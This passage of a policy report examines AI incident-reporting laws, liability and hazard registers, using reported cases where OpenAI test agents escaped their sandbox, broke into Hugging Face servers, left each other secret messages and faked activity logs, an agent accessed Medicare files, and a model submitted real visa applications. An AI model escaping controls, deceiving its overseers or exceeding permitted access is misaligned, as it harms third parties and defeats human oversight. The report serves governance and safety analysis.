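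| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident, including a serious cyber breach | 2 to 15 days, then updates | Events, harm, response, root cause, related near misses | AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Confidential |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same definition as California | 72 hours | Little more than a date and a summary | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by that office |

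All four deadlines depend on when the company finds out about the event or its own involvement. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore report very late without breaking the rule.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 fields, seven of them compulsory for a complete report, covering details such as the harm, the people affected, the economic setting and the AI system. Filing is voluntary. The framework is meant to let authorities in different countries compare their records, which is hard when one form has a field for root cause and another only has room for a short description. The OECD also has a separate category for near misses, defined as events that could plausibly have led to harm.

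Existing public databases can't replace such a form. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, while the OECD's monitor reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. The gap probably reflects different ways of counting. The OECD's monitor relies on news stories, which seldom include a tested root cause, and it can't include escapes that developers have kept quiet.

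### The Hugging Face break-in

On 26 August, OpenAI published its account of the July break-in. The entries below draw on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and on coverage by Axios (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026), Fortune (*OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026) and CyberScoop.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
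| Event | During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, mainly on 11–13 July |
| Harm | The agents ran code on 41 production servers, fully controlled at least one machine, and reached credentials and some internal data |
| Immediate cause | Agents trying to solve the test got round the controls that were supposed to isolate them |
| Root cause | Disputed |
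| Corrective action | Closer monitoring of agents' reasoning, tools and actions; alerts to staff within 30 minutes; an automatic pause if a problem stays unresolved; a central incident response process |
| Check | OpenAI ran its automated review system on records of the incident, and it flagged many of the dangerous actions |

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its role on 21 July.

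California decided that the event wasn't reportable. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. His claim was well supported for the three categories that require harm, because nobody had been injured and the known losses were far below $1 billion, but it is much harder to defend for the deception category.

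Arnold and Llerena split that category into three conditions in July. One is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. They thought this possible but unproven, since it was unclear from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's August investigation supplied some of the missing evidence. According to Mission Local's summary, agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

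The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. This exclusion probably doesn't apply to the break-in, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the break-in as excluded because it began in a safety evaluation, but SB 53's wording doesn't exclude every safety evaluation.

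The remaining condition is that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy because the harm was so limited. But one could reasonably argue that it was satisfied, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control, and the deception category doesn't require a catastrophe to happen. A careful official could have decided either way, though Snow gave his answer 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their findings.

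It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI filed anything through California's portal. KQED reports that the company told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which may or may not include a filing through the portal. If the event qualified and OpenAI discovered its role by 21 July, the report was due by 5 August. The state would have received four short answers three weeks before OpenAI published a full account of the causes.

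The European duty was easier to trigger, because OpenAI has signed the Code, which expressly covers cyberattacks. There is a fairly strong case that full control of a production machine was a serious breach. Lawyers could still argue about whether the duty covered the unreleased model, which wasn't yet on the European market. The AI Office doesn't publish individual reports, so outsiders can't tell whether it received one. New York's law wasn't yet in force.

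### The Medicare files

In June an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took at least a month to discover the access and another 10 to 40 days to report it, depending on when in August it found out.

Those facts cover the event and the dates on a cause-and-action form. The causes would be how the agent could reach the files and why OpenAI took so long to notice. Corrective action would have to address both, because blocking access to one website would not speed up detection.

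Under California's definition, unauthorised access to health files isn't enough to make an event reportable. Without deaths, injuries or enormous losses, only the deception category could apply, and the access alone doesn't show that the agent deceived OpenAI or that catastrophic risk had increased. If the event had qualified, a report on 10 September would have met the 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had discovered the access on 26 August or later, and the report would also have had to go to California. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have expired no later than 3 September.

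The European position is less certain, because opening a file may not amount to a serious breach and it is unclear how far the duty extends to harm outside the European Union. OpenAI's report to the government is known, but any filing in California or Brussels would be confidential, so OpenAI may have filed there without leaving a public record.

### Finding a root cause in a trained model

A trained model's error is harder to investigate than a failed valve or a pilot's mistake because the model's behaviour comes from billions of weights that no engineer chose individually. An investigator can take apart the valve, and the pilot can explain why she descended too early. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which helps, but the text can omit or misstate what produced the action.

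The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it can be to establish a cause. According to early accounts, the agents were looking for the answers to their test, but METR concluded in August that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked. Keeping the answers off any server that an agent could reach would remove the temptation if the agents wanted the answers, but might not if they wanted to understand the scorer. Outsiders can't easily determine the motive from OpenAI's report, which quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning, as *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains.

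Unlike accident investigators, AI developers can run the same model again with a single condition changed. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions. This is good evidence that the software and instructions affected the models' behaviour, and it doesn't depend on knowing the models' goals. An investigator could define a root cause as a condition that, when changed, makes the behaviour much rarer in repeated runs.

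The hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the attack. About 700 of the 1,200 agents that found the unsanctioned message board joined the attack. If the reduction had applied directly to them, about seven would still have joined, and one may have been enough. Agents also influence one another, which a test of one agent at a time would miss.

OpenAI's check on its review system has a similar limit. The system flagged actions from an incident whose details OpenAI already knew. This is a useful minimum test, since a monitor that missed those actions would be nearly worthless, but the next incident may look different. A nuclear operator would also want to know whether the same kind of event recurred after the corrective action, which in this case would take months of records to establish.

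An incident investigation should cover the organisation as well as the model. Activity leading up to the breach began in May, according to Fortune, and OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", Axios reports. The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research had limited ability to explain the delay. According to Mission Local, they examined only the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem.

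If a form has a single "root cause" box, a company can choose the least embarrassing explanation. An AI incident form should have separate boxes for what allowed the event, what in training or instructions made the model attempt it, and why nobody stopped it sooner. Each answer should include evidence and a confidence level. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer for why the model attempted it if the company says which experiment it will run next and when it will report the result.

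### Events that hurt nobody

If one escape in a hundred injures somebody, a form limited to injuries would receive its first report after about 100 escapes on average, when the developer might have learned the same lesson from the first escape. The TWA crash followed a single near miss that other airlines never heard about.

One of Anthropic's test incidents was a near miss of this kind. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of an American government form but found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode, which would be hard to fit into any of California's four categories even though it showed a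 model leaving a test and acting in the real world without instructions to do so.

Arnold and Llerena object that existing laws require a developer to determine whether a model deceived anyone or whether risk has increased before it knows whether to report. Officials want the reports so that they can answer those same questions. Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when no harm results, along with unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or failed safeguards.

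METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, so a duty to report every attempt would overwhelm the Office of Emergency Services with trivial cases. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists how to sort incident information among the choices California must make early. A reporting trigger that an engineer can check would help, as it does in the nuclear rules. For example, a developer could report whenever an agent enters a system outside the company without permission, or keeps running after an order to stop. The Hugging Face and Medicare events would both qualify under the first trigger, but cheating inside a closed exercise would not.

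Minor events could go to a voluntary reporting system like aviation's, preferably run by a body that can't punish anyone. California doesn't separate reporting from enforcement. Its incident reports are confidential, but the Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, may pass them to other authorities. This gives developers a reason to describe their own mistakes briefly.

Officials and companies have started moving towards wider reporting. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A White House task force declared in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process. Hoefer notes that the practices federal agencies published the same month are voluntary. In Britain, the chair of the House of Commons Science,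 Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister to ask which reporting requirements apply to such incidents and whether they are adequate (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

In November a panel convened by California's governor recommended expanding incident reports and cutting their deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains. The plan, which needs the Legislature's approval, would also let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. After every such order, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This requirement would add some of the steps missing from the present form, but only for events serious enough to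 justify a shutdown.

A 48-hour deadline works better for reporting that an incident happened than for explaining why. OpenAI took 36 days from acknowledging the Hugging Face break-in to publishing its technical report, and a company required to name a root cause in two days would mostly be guessing. California could ask for the basic facts within 48 hours and a full report within 60 days, covering the causes, the corrective actions and a date for checking those actions. The full report should still be due even if the incident turns out to be less alarming than it first looked.

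## Who must act on an entry, and who can go to court

Writing a hazard in a register doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. The duty has to come from an owner who is responsible for the entry, a regulator who can punish neglect, or a court that can order someone to pay or stop. For catastrophic AI hazards in late 2026, ownership is often unclear, fines are small outside Europe, and courts can do little until somebody gets hurt.

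### One department for each risk

In Britain, the department that scores a risk for the national register also leads on planning, response and recovery. The Cabinet Office says this makes one department clearly accountable and puts the people with the most relevant expertise and contacts in charge. This works well for a cattle disease, because vets, farmers and laboratories already deal with that department's officials.

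It works less well for an AI agent that escapes to rented servers abroad and disables a payment system. The Treasury would worry about the banks, the National Cyber Security Centre about the intrusion, the AI Security Institute about the model, and the Foreign Office about the country hosting the servers. Each could reasonably expect another to lead. If the register has no separate entry for loss of control, nobody has to decide beforehand which of them should.

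The Covid-19 Inquiry wanted to abolish the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole system and have the Cabinet Office lead instead. The government kept the model, with the Cabinet Office sharing the lead, and has promised independent panels to examine its plans for such emergencies. A House of Lords committee has since called for a dedicated cabinet minister for national resilience and a chief resilience officer, according to ITPro's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*. A single minister could settle disputes between departments quickly, but would know less about AI models than the specialists. For loss of control, the government could state in advance which department would lead on the first day and when the Cabinet Office would take over.

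Ownership also has little legal force. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires local bodies such as councils and fire services to assess risks and plan for emergencies, but doesn't put the same general duty on central departments. The government is preparing a review of the Act, which would be a good opportunity to add this duty.

### What Britain announced in October

In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, named no plan or exercise for loss of control. Work on a plan had at least begun by 12 October, when the Cabinet Office and three other public bodies issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It said that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Such incidents could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

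The government also said it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The changes might cover loss of control and ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, criticized the plan in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She pointed out that it contained no new power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers, and that any reporting duty might fall only on the victims.

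A week later the government tabled an amendment that would help it find out how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that detailed regulations and a consultation will follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller, in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece by a member of the technology company HelmGuard, describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Both may be right, since the power could be broad but apply only after such an incident.

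Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. According to Miller, when Chi Onwurah, a member of Parliament, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would capture, he replied that he might have to write to her. That is a poor sign for a reporting rule, although the Hugging Face break-in seems an obvious example.

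Reporting near misses would remain voluntary, according to Miller. He describes an agent at HelmGuard that tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems. The company's defences stopped it, so there was no incident to report. Polo's worry about victims also remains important until the regulations appear. After the July break-in, Hugging Face could describe the damage, but OpenAI held most of the evidence about the cause. If only one of them had been required to report, the report would have been incomplete.

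### What a missing or false filing costs

California, New York and the European Union already have enforceable duties for frontier developers.

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The state Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
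| EU AI Act | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In California, a developer can be fined for failing to report an incident, failing to send or publish a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaking its own safety framework. A statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt. The fine applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller company covered by the law could fail to report an incident without risking this fine.

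A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The largest fine the European Commission could impose on the same company would be $600 million, or 11 days' revenue. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching its duties, giving incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's questions, or refusing access to a model. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which is probably a stronger threat than any fine. It has had these powers over general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it will use them.

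The American fines give companies some reason to comply. A lawsuit by an Attorney General brings bad publicity and questions from lawyers, which a company preparing to sell shares has reason to avoid. But a $1 million penalty gives a company little financial reason to file a report that might expose it to billions of dollars in damages.

Members of the public can't use SB 53 to sue a developer over a missing report. The law does let employees sue if the developer punishes them for raising certain safety concerns. Anyone else needs another legal basis to sue.

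### A lawsuit on a printed form

California Legislature's *2023 California Code* (2023) requires the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to provide official forms for common kinds of lawsuit. Someone suing over an injury can fill in California Courts' *COMPLAINT—Personal Injury, Property Damage, Wrongful Death* (2024) and must attach at least one cause of action to it. The claimant ticks a box for each attachment: motor vehicle, general negligence, intentional tort (deliberate harm), products liability, premises liability or "other". Other boxes list losses such as lost wages, medical expenses and property damage.

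A claimant uses the Judicial Council of California's *Cause Of Action-General Negligence* (2007) to name the defendant, give the date and place, and describe the acts that caused the damage. California Courts' *Cause of Action—Products Liability* (2007) is for people who claim that a defective product harmed them. The table below fills in the main fields for a customer who cuts her hand in the metal workshop, and for LOC-01 as it stands. The workshop example uses a customer because an injured employee in California usually has to claim workers' compensation instead of suing her employer.

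| Field | The cut hand | LOC-01 |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | The customer | Potentially everyone |
| Defendant | The workshop, the panel maker or both | The developer |
| Date and place | Tuesday, by the loading door | None |
| Losses | Medical bills and two weeks' wages | None yet |
| Reasons for liability | The workshop left a sharp edge unguarded | The developer runs an agent that might escape |

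The customer can complete the court forms in half an hour, but nobody can complete them for a risk that has not yet caused harm, because the forms are for harm that has already happened to somebody. Sacramento County Public Law Library's *Filing a Complaint to Start a Civil Lawsuit in California* explains that a claimant whose case fits no printed form can write a complaint from scratch, but a negligence claim would still require damage.

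The forms allow a claimant who doesn't know a defendant's name to sue a "Doe" and identify the person later. This suits cases involving AI agents, because a company in Hugging Face's position could, in principle, begin a lawsuit before it knew whose agents had broken in.

Even after a disaster, many victims might get no compensation. Suppose the escaped agent shuts down card payments for three weeks and a café loses most of its income. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak could not recover lost income in negligence if they had suffered no injury or property damage. The café's owner would probably face the same obstacle.

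### The lawsuit against the particle collider

People can also ask a court to prevent harm. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider from operating. They feared that it might produce a microscopic black hole, or one of two kinds of exotic particle that could set off a runaway reaction, and argued that any of the three could destroy the Earth. They sued the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and CERN, the European organisation that built the machine.

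In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (US District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2008), the claim depended on whether the collider counted as a "major Federal action" under the National Environmental Policy Act, so the court looked at how much the United States had paid and how much it controlled. Judge Helen Gillmor noted that American agencies had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9%. Earlier courts had found that a federal share of 10% or less wasn't enough. The United States was also only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. Gillmor therefore dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

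Gillmor never decided whether the collider was safe. She acknowledged that the debate concerned more than just physicists, but held that Congress had not intended the environmental law to bring that debate into federal court. She also left open whether the two men had standing, the right to bring the case.

Wagner appealed and lost in 2010 on that question. The ruling, reproduced in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), required him to show that he faced an actual injury or a credible threat of one, that the defendants' conduct was linked to it, and that the court could likely remedy it. "Speculative fear of future harm" didn't count as an injury. He also failed on the other two points, because CERN controlled the collider and he had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so an order against the American agencies wouldn't have shut the collider down.

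A claimant suing an American AI developer would find control and remedy easier to establish, since the developer runs the model and an American court can order it to stop. Proving injury would still be the main obstacle. A developer's own estimate of a 4% chance of catastrophe would help show a credible threat much more than a stranger's fears would. But a danger shared by everyone is hard to present as an injury to one claimant, and federal judges are usually reluctant to settle a scientific dispute that they can leave to Congress.

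### Strict liability for catastrophes

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a model bill for American states. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, as courts have long treated blasting with explosives. A developer would be liable for a catastrophe without proof of negligence or of a defect in the model.

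Under existing product law, a claimant can use strict liability against the maker of a defective product, but still has to show a defect. *CACI No. 1200. Strict Liability*, part of the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instructions, quotes a ruling that strict liability has never meant absolute liability. A defect would be hard to show in a trained model whose behaviour nobody can fully explain, and the ARCH Act would remove that difficulty.

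The bill would apply if one developer's models caused at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months, or if they significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Victims could sue individually or as a class. The state's Attorney General could seek up to $5 million per violation, with no such limit in infrastructure cases. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the whole loss and could then recover a share from the others. A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously, or use a contract to pass the cost to its customers.

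These thresholds have odd results. If a model caused 99 deaths, the victims' families would have to rely on existing law, but one more death would let all 100 families sue under strict liability. The draft also uses the phrase "high-capability AI model" in several important places without defining it, so a state legislature would need to add a definition.

The most serious objection is that no company could pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss to society is $10 billion. The company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $100 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Strict liability doesn't change this, and the ARCH Act doesn't require insurance. American nuclear operators, by contrast, must carry insurance and contribute to a shared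 fund after a large accident, in exchange for a cap on their liability.

As a partial answer, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court could add punitive damages for the larger risk. Companies would then pay while they still exist, but a jury would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was.

Critics can also object that the bill puts liability in the wrong place. It exempts businesses that use a model, even though a bank that gives an agent control of its payment system may be better able to prevent a disaster than the developer. Other laws would still apply to the bank, but they would usually require proof of fault. Developers of open-weight models would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those caused by versions that strangers had modified. Supporters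 would reply that a developer who can't recall a dangerous model should think harder before releasing it. That reply is fair for the most dangerous models but weaker for a model whose main effect is to let small companies and universities do research.

The bill would still improve on negligence law in one respect. Judges and juries are poorly equipped to decide whether a laboratory tested a model carefully enough. Under strict liability, the developer, which knows far more than they do, has to decide how much care is worth paying for.

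### Whether liability makes companies record less

A claimant's lawyers can demand a company's internal documents. If LOC-01 recorded that nobody had tested a way to shut down escaped copies, and the agent then escaped, the entry would be strong evidence that the developer knew of the danger and carried on. A cautious company lawyer might therefore want staff to write "remote" instead of a percentage, or to discuss the hazard in a meeting instead of writing it down. California keeps incident reports from the public, but a court can still order the developer to hand over its own copy.

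Strict liability should weaken the motive to keep thin records, since the claimant wouldn't have to prove what the developer knew. But it can also discourage corrective action. California courts don't let a claimant use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because that would discourage repairs. In 1974 the state's Supreme Court decided that this protection doesn't apply to strict product liability. If a developer retrained a model after an incident, a claimant could therefore use the change as evidence that the earlier version was defective.

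Keeping no record is also risky. A developer that never assessed an obvious hazard looks careless, and its staff may still testify that they raised it. Medicine offers some evidence that admitting mistakes need not cause a flood of lawsuits. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation, new claims fell by about a third, as Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan at the time, so the programme may explain only part of the drop.

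Aviation has a compromise that AI regulators could copy. In lawsuits for damages, American courts can't admit the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the probable cause of a crash, but lawyers can use the facts that its investigators collected. A similar rule for AI would keep a developer's root cause analysis out of a damages case but let claimants use its logs, test results and register entries. The protection should cover only analyses that the developer filed with a regulator on time.

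## What separate entries miss: shared causes and unlisted hazards

No single entry in a hazard register gives the chance that at least one of the listed hazards occurs. Assessors who consider each entry separately can also miss a cause that several hazards share, and the register omits any hazard that nobody has thought of.

### Ten risks of 1%

Suppose a developer's register lists ten catastrophic risks, each with a 1% chance of happening in the next five years. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding any one of them is 0.99, and the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times. The chance that at least one occurs is therefore

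1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

or about 9.6%. A board that would never knowingly accept a 10% chance of catastrophe could approve all ten entries one at a time, because none of them shows more than 1%.

The chance that at least one risk occurs changes if the risks are related. If a single event would set off all ten, that chance is only 1%, but all ten then occur together, so disasters are rarer but much worse. Adding up the entries still gives an upper limit, here 10%, because the chance of at least one can never exceed the sum.

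Some pressures raise the likelihood of every listed risk at once. A developer racing its competitors may test its models for less time, postpone security work and give its agents wider access. If this raised each of ten risks from 1% to 3%, and the risks were otherwise independent, the chance of at least one occurring would rise from 9.6% to about 26%. All ten entries could remain in the same likelihood band on the British register.

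### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers add a second safeguard because two are unlikely to fail at the same time. If two filters each miss 1% of an AI agent's dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, both will miss one dangerous action in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that a tenth of each filter's misses have a cause that defeats both filters. The shared cause produces a joint miss 0.1% of the time, and each filter also misses 0.9% for reasons of its own:

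0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108

The pair now fails about once in 925, nearly eleven times as often as before. The shared cause accounts for almost all of these failures, so halving each filter's separate misses would only reduce the pair's failure rate from 0.00108 to 0.00102.

Nuclear engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several components. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami left the plant with one working emergency generator out of 13. Multiplying the failure rates of the individual generators would have given a tiny probability of such a loss, because that calculation leaves out the chance that a single flood disables many of them.

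AI safeguards can also fail from a shared cause, because many of them are AI models too. A developer may monitor an agent with a model trained on much of the same data. If hidden instructions on a web page mislead the agent, they may also mislead a monitor that reads the page. When an entry lists "output filter" and "reasoning monitor" as two safeguards, readers can't tell from it whether both run on the same model.

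Developers can measure some of this overlap by running both safeguards on the same 10,000 simulated attacks. If each misses 100 and their failures are independent, about one attack should get past both, so eleven would suggest a shared cause. The test covers only the attacks that testers thought of, so the real overlap could be larger. A register could also list the model, supplier or team that each safeguard depends on. Sorting by that field would show how many entries share a dependency.

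Copies of a single model create a similar risk on a larger scale. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same AI agent, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure every year. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals have one in a typical year, and their neighbours can take the patients. If the failures come from a flaw in the shared model, all 1,000 hospitals fail together in one year out of 100, and none fail in the other 99. Both cases average ten failures a year, and each hospital's register shows the same 1%.

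In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) call this pattern "correlation" and note that accuracy tests don't reveal it. The global IT outage of July 2024 followed this pattern, though AI didn't cause it. One faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

### When AI makes other hazards worse

The International Science Council, a worldwide body of scientific organisations, has found that AI modifies or amplifies other hazards. If so, its effects are spread across a register's entries for cyber attacks, epidemics and other emergencies. The owner of each entry can describe AI's effect on one emergency, but somebody also has to consider two emergencies that AI makes worse in the same year. The British register's linked scenarios do some of this for other combinations of risks.

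*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives an example that would span several entries. An AI race between countries raises tensions, and an authoritarian regime then uses AI to launch a cyber attack on an autonomous weapons system. Separate entries for war, cyber attacks and weapons could each be accurate and still leave out this sequence.

Interactions can also cause damage when no single part has an obvious fault. On 6 May 2010, a large automated sell order, followed by rapid selling by other programs, wiped almost $1 trillion off the value of American shares, but prices recovered within half an hour. A separate safety assessment of each trading program might well have found nothing wrong. Chin uses this "flash crash" as an example of how years of gradual automation can end in a sudden failure.

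### Hazards nobody has listed

If a developer tests a model for 40 dangerous abilities and finds none, the results may be a reason for confidence about those 40, but they can't show that the list of hazards is complete.

New technology can make a good list of hazards incomplete. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, give the example of models that can read very long documents. A user can give such a model the knowledge it needs to help make a biological weapon, so removing dangerous material from the training data no longer deals with the whole hazard. An assessor who assumed that a model could help only by using knowledge from its training would miss this.

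According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Methods for doing so are immature, partly because a frontier model's abilities depend on how users word their requests and which tools they connect to it.

Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a model without keeping to predefined categories of risk. Some of the testers should come from outside the company, which should promise not to suppress their findings. This can find hazards that a fixed set of tests would miss. But when the testers stop finding new hazards, they may have run out of ideas rather than found everything.

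AI developers could estimate how many hazards they have missed by borrowing a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish they haven't caught. Suppose two teams look for hazards separately. One lists 40 and the other 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it probably finds about half of all hazards, which suggests a total of 60. The two lists together contain 50, leaving about ten that neither team found.

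The estimate is too low if both teams have read the same papers. If they shared 25 hazards instead of 20, the estimate of unlisted hazards would fall to three, even though the teams had found fewer in total. It also leaves out hazards that neither team could have imagined. The estimate is still useful as a rough minimum, and a developer that got an estimate of ten unlisted hazards would have good reason to keep looking.

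### Step-by-step pathways

One remedy is to write out the steps by which a hazard leads to harm. Chin does this for six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. In the biological example, a developer releases an AI tool for biological design, and a malicious user then designs, produces and releases a dangerous agent. Safeguards can act early, when a developer limits the tool's abilities, or later, when health services limit the spread of disease. An ordinary entry lists causes in one box and safeguards in another, without showing which safeguard acts on which cause.

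A pathway also shows where safeguards are hard to add. In gradual loss of control, useful AI systems displace workers until many people can't earn a living and lose much of their say over their own lives. Few people would want to stop the first step, because they are paying for useful AI. Most safeguards have to come later, by managing how society adopts AI and meeting the needs of people who lose their jobs.

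Comparing pathways can reveal steps they share. In Chin's pathway for sudden loss of control, which comes from a fictional scenario, a superintelligent AI makes biological weapons and builds drones. A human attacker with a biological design tool might also make biological weapons, so preparing for pandemics could help against both hazards. A government might give the two entries to different departments, but both entries would be wrong if those preparations failed.

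Chin follows only one scenario for each risk and assigns no probabilities or severities, so assessors can't rank the risks or add them up from the pathways alone. Some steps are also very general. In the geopolitical pathway, any event could trigger the conflict, which may be true but gives an assessor little to watch for.

### One hazard through a probabilistic workbook

Wisakanto and colleagues add numbers to the pathways. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, in which nuclear engineers break a possible accident into steps and estimate the chance of each. Their tool is a spreadsheet workbook, which was an early test version when they described it. Assessors work through ten groups of features, covering what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society or nature it could harm. They consider the harm a system could cause by succeeding at something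 dangerous or failing at something useful.

LOC-01, the invented entry for an AI agent inside a developer's network, shows how the workbook operates. The percentages below are also invented.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| The agent copies itself to outside servers within five years | 10% |
| The developer can't shut down the copies | 30% |
| The copies disable hospital systems, and between 700 and 40,000 people die | 10% |

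Multiplying the steps gives 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.003, or 0.3%. The assessor has to estimate the second step for agents that have already escaped, because those agents are probably better than average at avoiding shutdown. Using a 3% estimate for ordinary agents instead would make the result ten times too low.

The workbook has likelihood levels from 0 to 8 and severity levels from 1 to 6. A chance of 0.3% is likelihood level 6, and at least 700 deaths is severity level 3. A table converts this pair into a risk level of 5 on a scale from 0 to 9.

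An assessor can enter a second outcome for the same hazard. If there is a 0.1% chance that the surviving copies cut off electricity across several countries for months and kill at least 3.5 million people, the chance of the whole pathway is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.001, or about one in 33,000. This outcome has likelihood level 4 and severity level 5, which give a risk level of 6. The rarer outcome ranks higher, which is reasonable because its expected deaths are at least 105, compared with 2 to 120 for the hospital failure. The British AI toolkit would give both outcomes the same score.

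The workbook then produces a report card with the highest risk level in each group and overall, so LOC-01 contributes a 6. Reporting only the highest level can understate the combined risk of several scenarios. If an assessor found ten independent scenarios like the hospital failure, each with a 0.3% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 3%. That would be risk level 6, but the report card would show 5 if these were the only scenarios. A separate grid counts the scenarios at each likelihood and severity, so a careful reader could notice all ten and calculate the combined chance.

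Team members make their estimates separately, discuss large differences and keep the highest remaining estimate. This protects against complacency, but a larger team is more likely to include someone with a very high estimate, so comparing two systems fairly requires teams of similar size.

The likelihood scale also has a gap. The lowest level covers chances up to one in a trillion, and the next starts at one in 100 million, so someone who estimates one in a billion has to choose between them. For a catastrophe that kills at least 500 million people, the higher level gives a risk level of 6 and the lower gives 0.

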